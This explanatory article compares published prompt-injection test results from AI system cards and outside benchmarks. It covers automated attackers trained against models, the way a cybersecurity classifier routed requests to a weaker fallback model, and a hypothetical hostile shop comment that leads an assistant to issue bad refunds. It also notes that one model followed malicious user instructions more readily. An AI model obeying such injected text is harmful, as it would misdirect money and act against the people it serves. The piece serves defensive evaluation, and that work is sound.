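System cards provide far more systematic measurements of indirect injection than incident reports can. The figures here are from September and October 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

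For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports four tests, each run without and then with extra protection. In coding and computer use, the extra protection was probes that inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In browsing, it was auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that approves actions. For coding, the security company Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on the test scenarios, then ran it unchanged against the new models. For computer use, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly against the test cases. For browsing, testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them.

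| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, protection off | Scenarios breached, protection off | Successful attempts, protection on | Scenarios breached, protection on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
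| Browsing | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. The only difference is that Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate sixfold. A developer who ran only the first test would have greatly underestimated how often attacks could succeed.

The browsing result is strong, but even if 2.7% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. The attackers also hadn't tailored their attacks to auto mode.

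Anthropic describes the coding and computer-use tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. That seems right for a programmer's private coding agent, but less so for the shop, where a thief can open the chat window, place a cheap order and experiment for as long as nobody is watching the logs.

### A safeguard that led to a weaker model

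Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures in the coding tests unexpectedly came from requests that a cybersecurity classifier blocked. When this happens, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic runs classifiers that block certain cybersecurity and biology requests to Fable 5.1, and these stayed on in every test.

In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8 this way. Attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

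The classifier worked as intended to keep a powerful model from helping with cyberattacks, but it also routed the request to a branch of the pipeline that was worse at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8 because the classifier selected which requests that model received, and those may have contained the more effective attacks. The attacker had also trained on earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8. On a separate benchmark of fixed attacks, the success rate was nearly the same whether the fallback, Opus 4.8, answered (0.06%) or Fable 5.1 did (0.07%). The shop should test its assistant with any backup model in place, and include attacks aimed at the backup.

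A model that resists injection can still comply with malicious requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. But as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, and Anthropic warns that in some situations it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

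### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports direct and indirect prompt injection results separately. It tests its models partly with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an update of 3 August 2026 put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against GPT-Red's direct attacks at about 0.05%. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, with rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for its sister model Terra and 2.94% for another sister model, Luna. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones in October, which implies failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

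| OpenAI model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |

The indirect rate matters more for a shop whose assistant reads public comments, and it was still roughly one in 35 for the newer model. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses to fix before release. This is sensible, but a low score against an attacker that helped improve the model may not carry over to an attacker that uses different methods.

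### Why the figures don't make a ranking

The tests that produced GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Fable 5.1's 9.3% differed in their attackers, tasks, safeguards and opportunity to try again, so these numbers don't establish that GPT-6 Sol is safer. Even for a single model, the published rate can change a great deal with the test.

| Model | Lower figure | Higher figure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
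| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts, July | 4.8% after 15 attempts, September | More scenarios and attacks, and fallbacks switched on |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8% in OpenAI's tests | 19.0% in Trajectory Labs' tests of Codex | Attacks, tasks and surrounding program |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes | 2.1% of attempts | 45% of scenarios | What counts as one success |

In the last row, both figures come from the same 8,000 attempts. If $s_i$ of the 200 attempts on scenario $i$ succeed, the two rates are

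$$\text{by attempt} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{40} s_i}{40 \times 200} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{by scenario} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0]}{40}$$

About 164 attempts succeeded, spread over 18 scenarios. The success rate per attempt is more useful if the developer expects to catch an attacker quickly, and the rate per scenario if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Anthropic's February 2026 system card also showed attacks succeeding more often with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from the same period, didn't separate results by type of agent environment.

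The Gray Swan benchmark behind the Opus 5 row comes closest to a fair comparison, because one outside company runs the same attacks on every developer's models. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. After 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other developers' models.

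A gap that large is probably partly real, but it doesn't support an exact ranking. The Claude models ran with their usual blocking classifiers but without protection designed for injection, while the others ran on public services that may have had extra safeguards. The attacks were also fixed, and many of them fit the models that competitors had targeted in the original competitions. Those models tend to do worse as a result, so Anthropic left them out of its comparison. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the chart shows only how models handle attacks developed against other models.

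### Whether to fix the problem or contain it

The Decoder's July article *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* followed tests in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In September's coding tests, the stronger attacker succeeded against the same model at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without probes. These results can both be right, since a developer can protect one kind of work well and another badly. According to the July article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

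The National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view, and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run its own hijacking tests and helped create the Gray Swan benchmark with its British counterpart and several developers. Gray Swan has to keep renewing the benchmark as models and attacks change, which fits a continuing risk better than a flaw that developers can fix once, although the US center's role in creating it doesn't imply a view on whether the problem can be solved. Microsoft's fix for Copilot is also compatible with a continuing risk, because a company can close one route to its data without making the model immune to other hostile text.

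The difference between fixing and containing is easier to see if the risk is divided into three parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attack arrives}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{limits fail} \mid \text{model obeys})$$

The rates in system cards estimate only the middle term, so TechRepublic warns against reading OpenAI's percentages as the chance of a real breach. Better training and filters lower the middle term, while the centre's advice concerns the last term.

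Suppose someone posts a hostile comment on the shop's page about damaged goods, and the assistant reads that page in 1,000 customers' conversations before the comment is removed. If the model follows the comment 3% of the time, it will attempt about 30 bad refunds. Halving that rate would still leave about 15. A payment system that sends refunds only to the customer's own card or shop credit would block all 30 if the comment directs the money to a stranger's account. It would block none if the comment instead leads the assistant to refund customers who aren't owed refunds.
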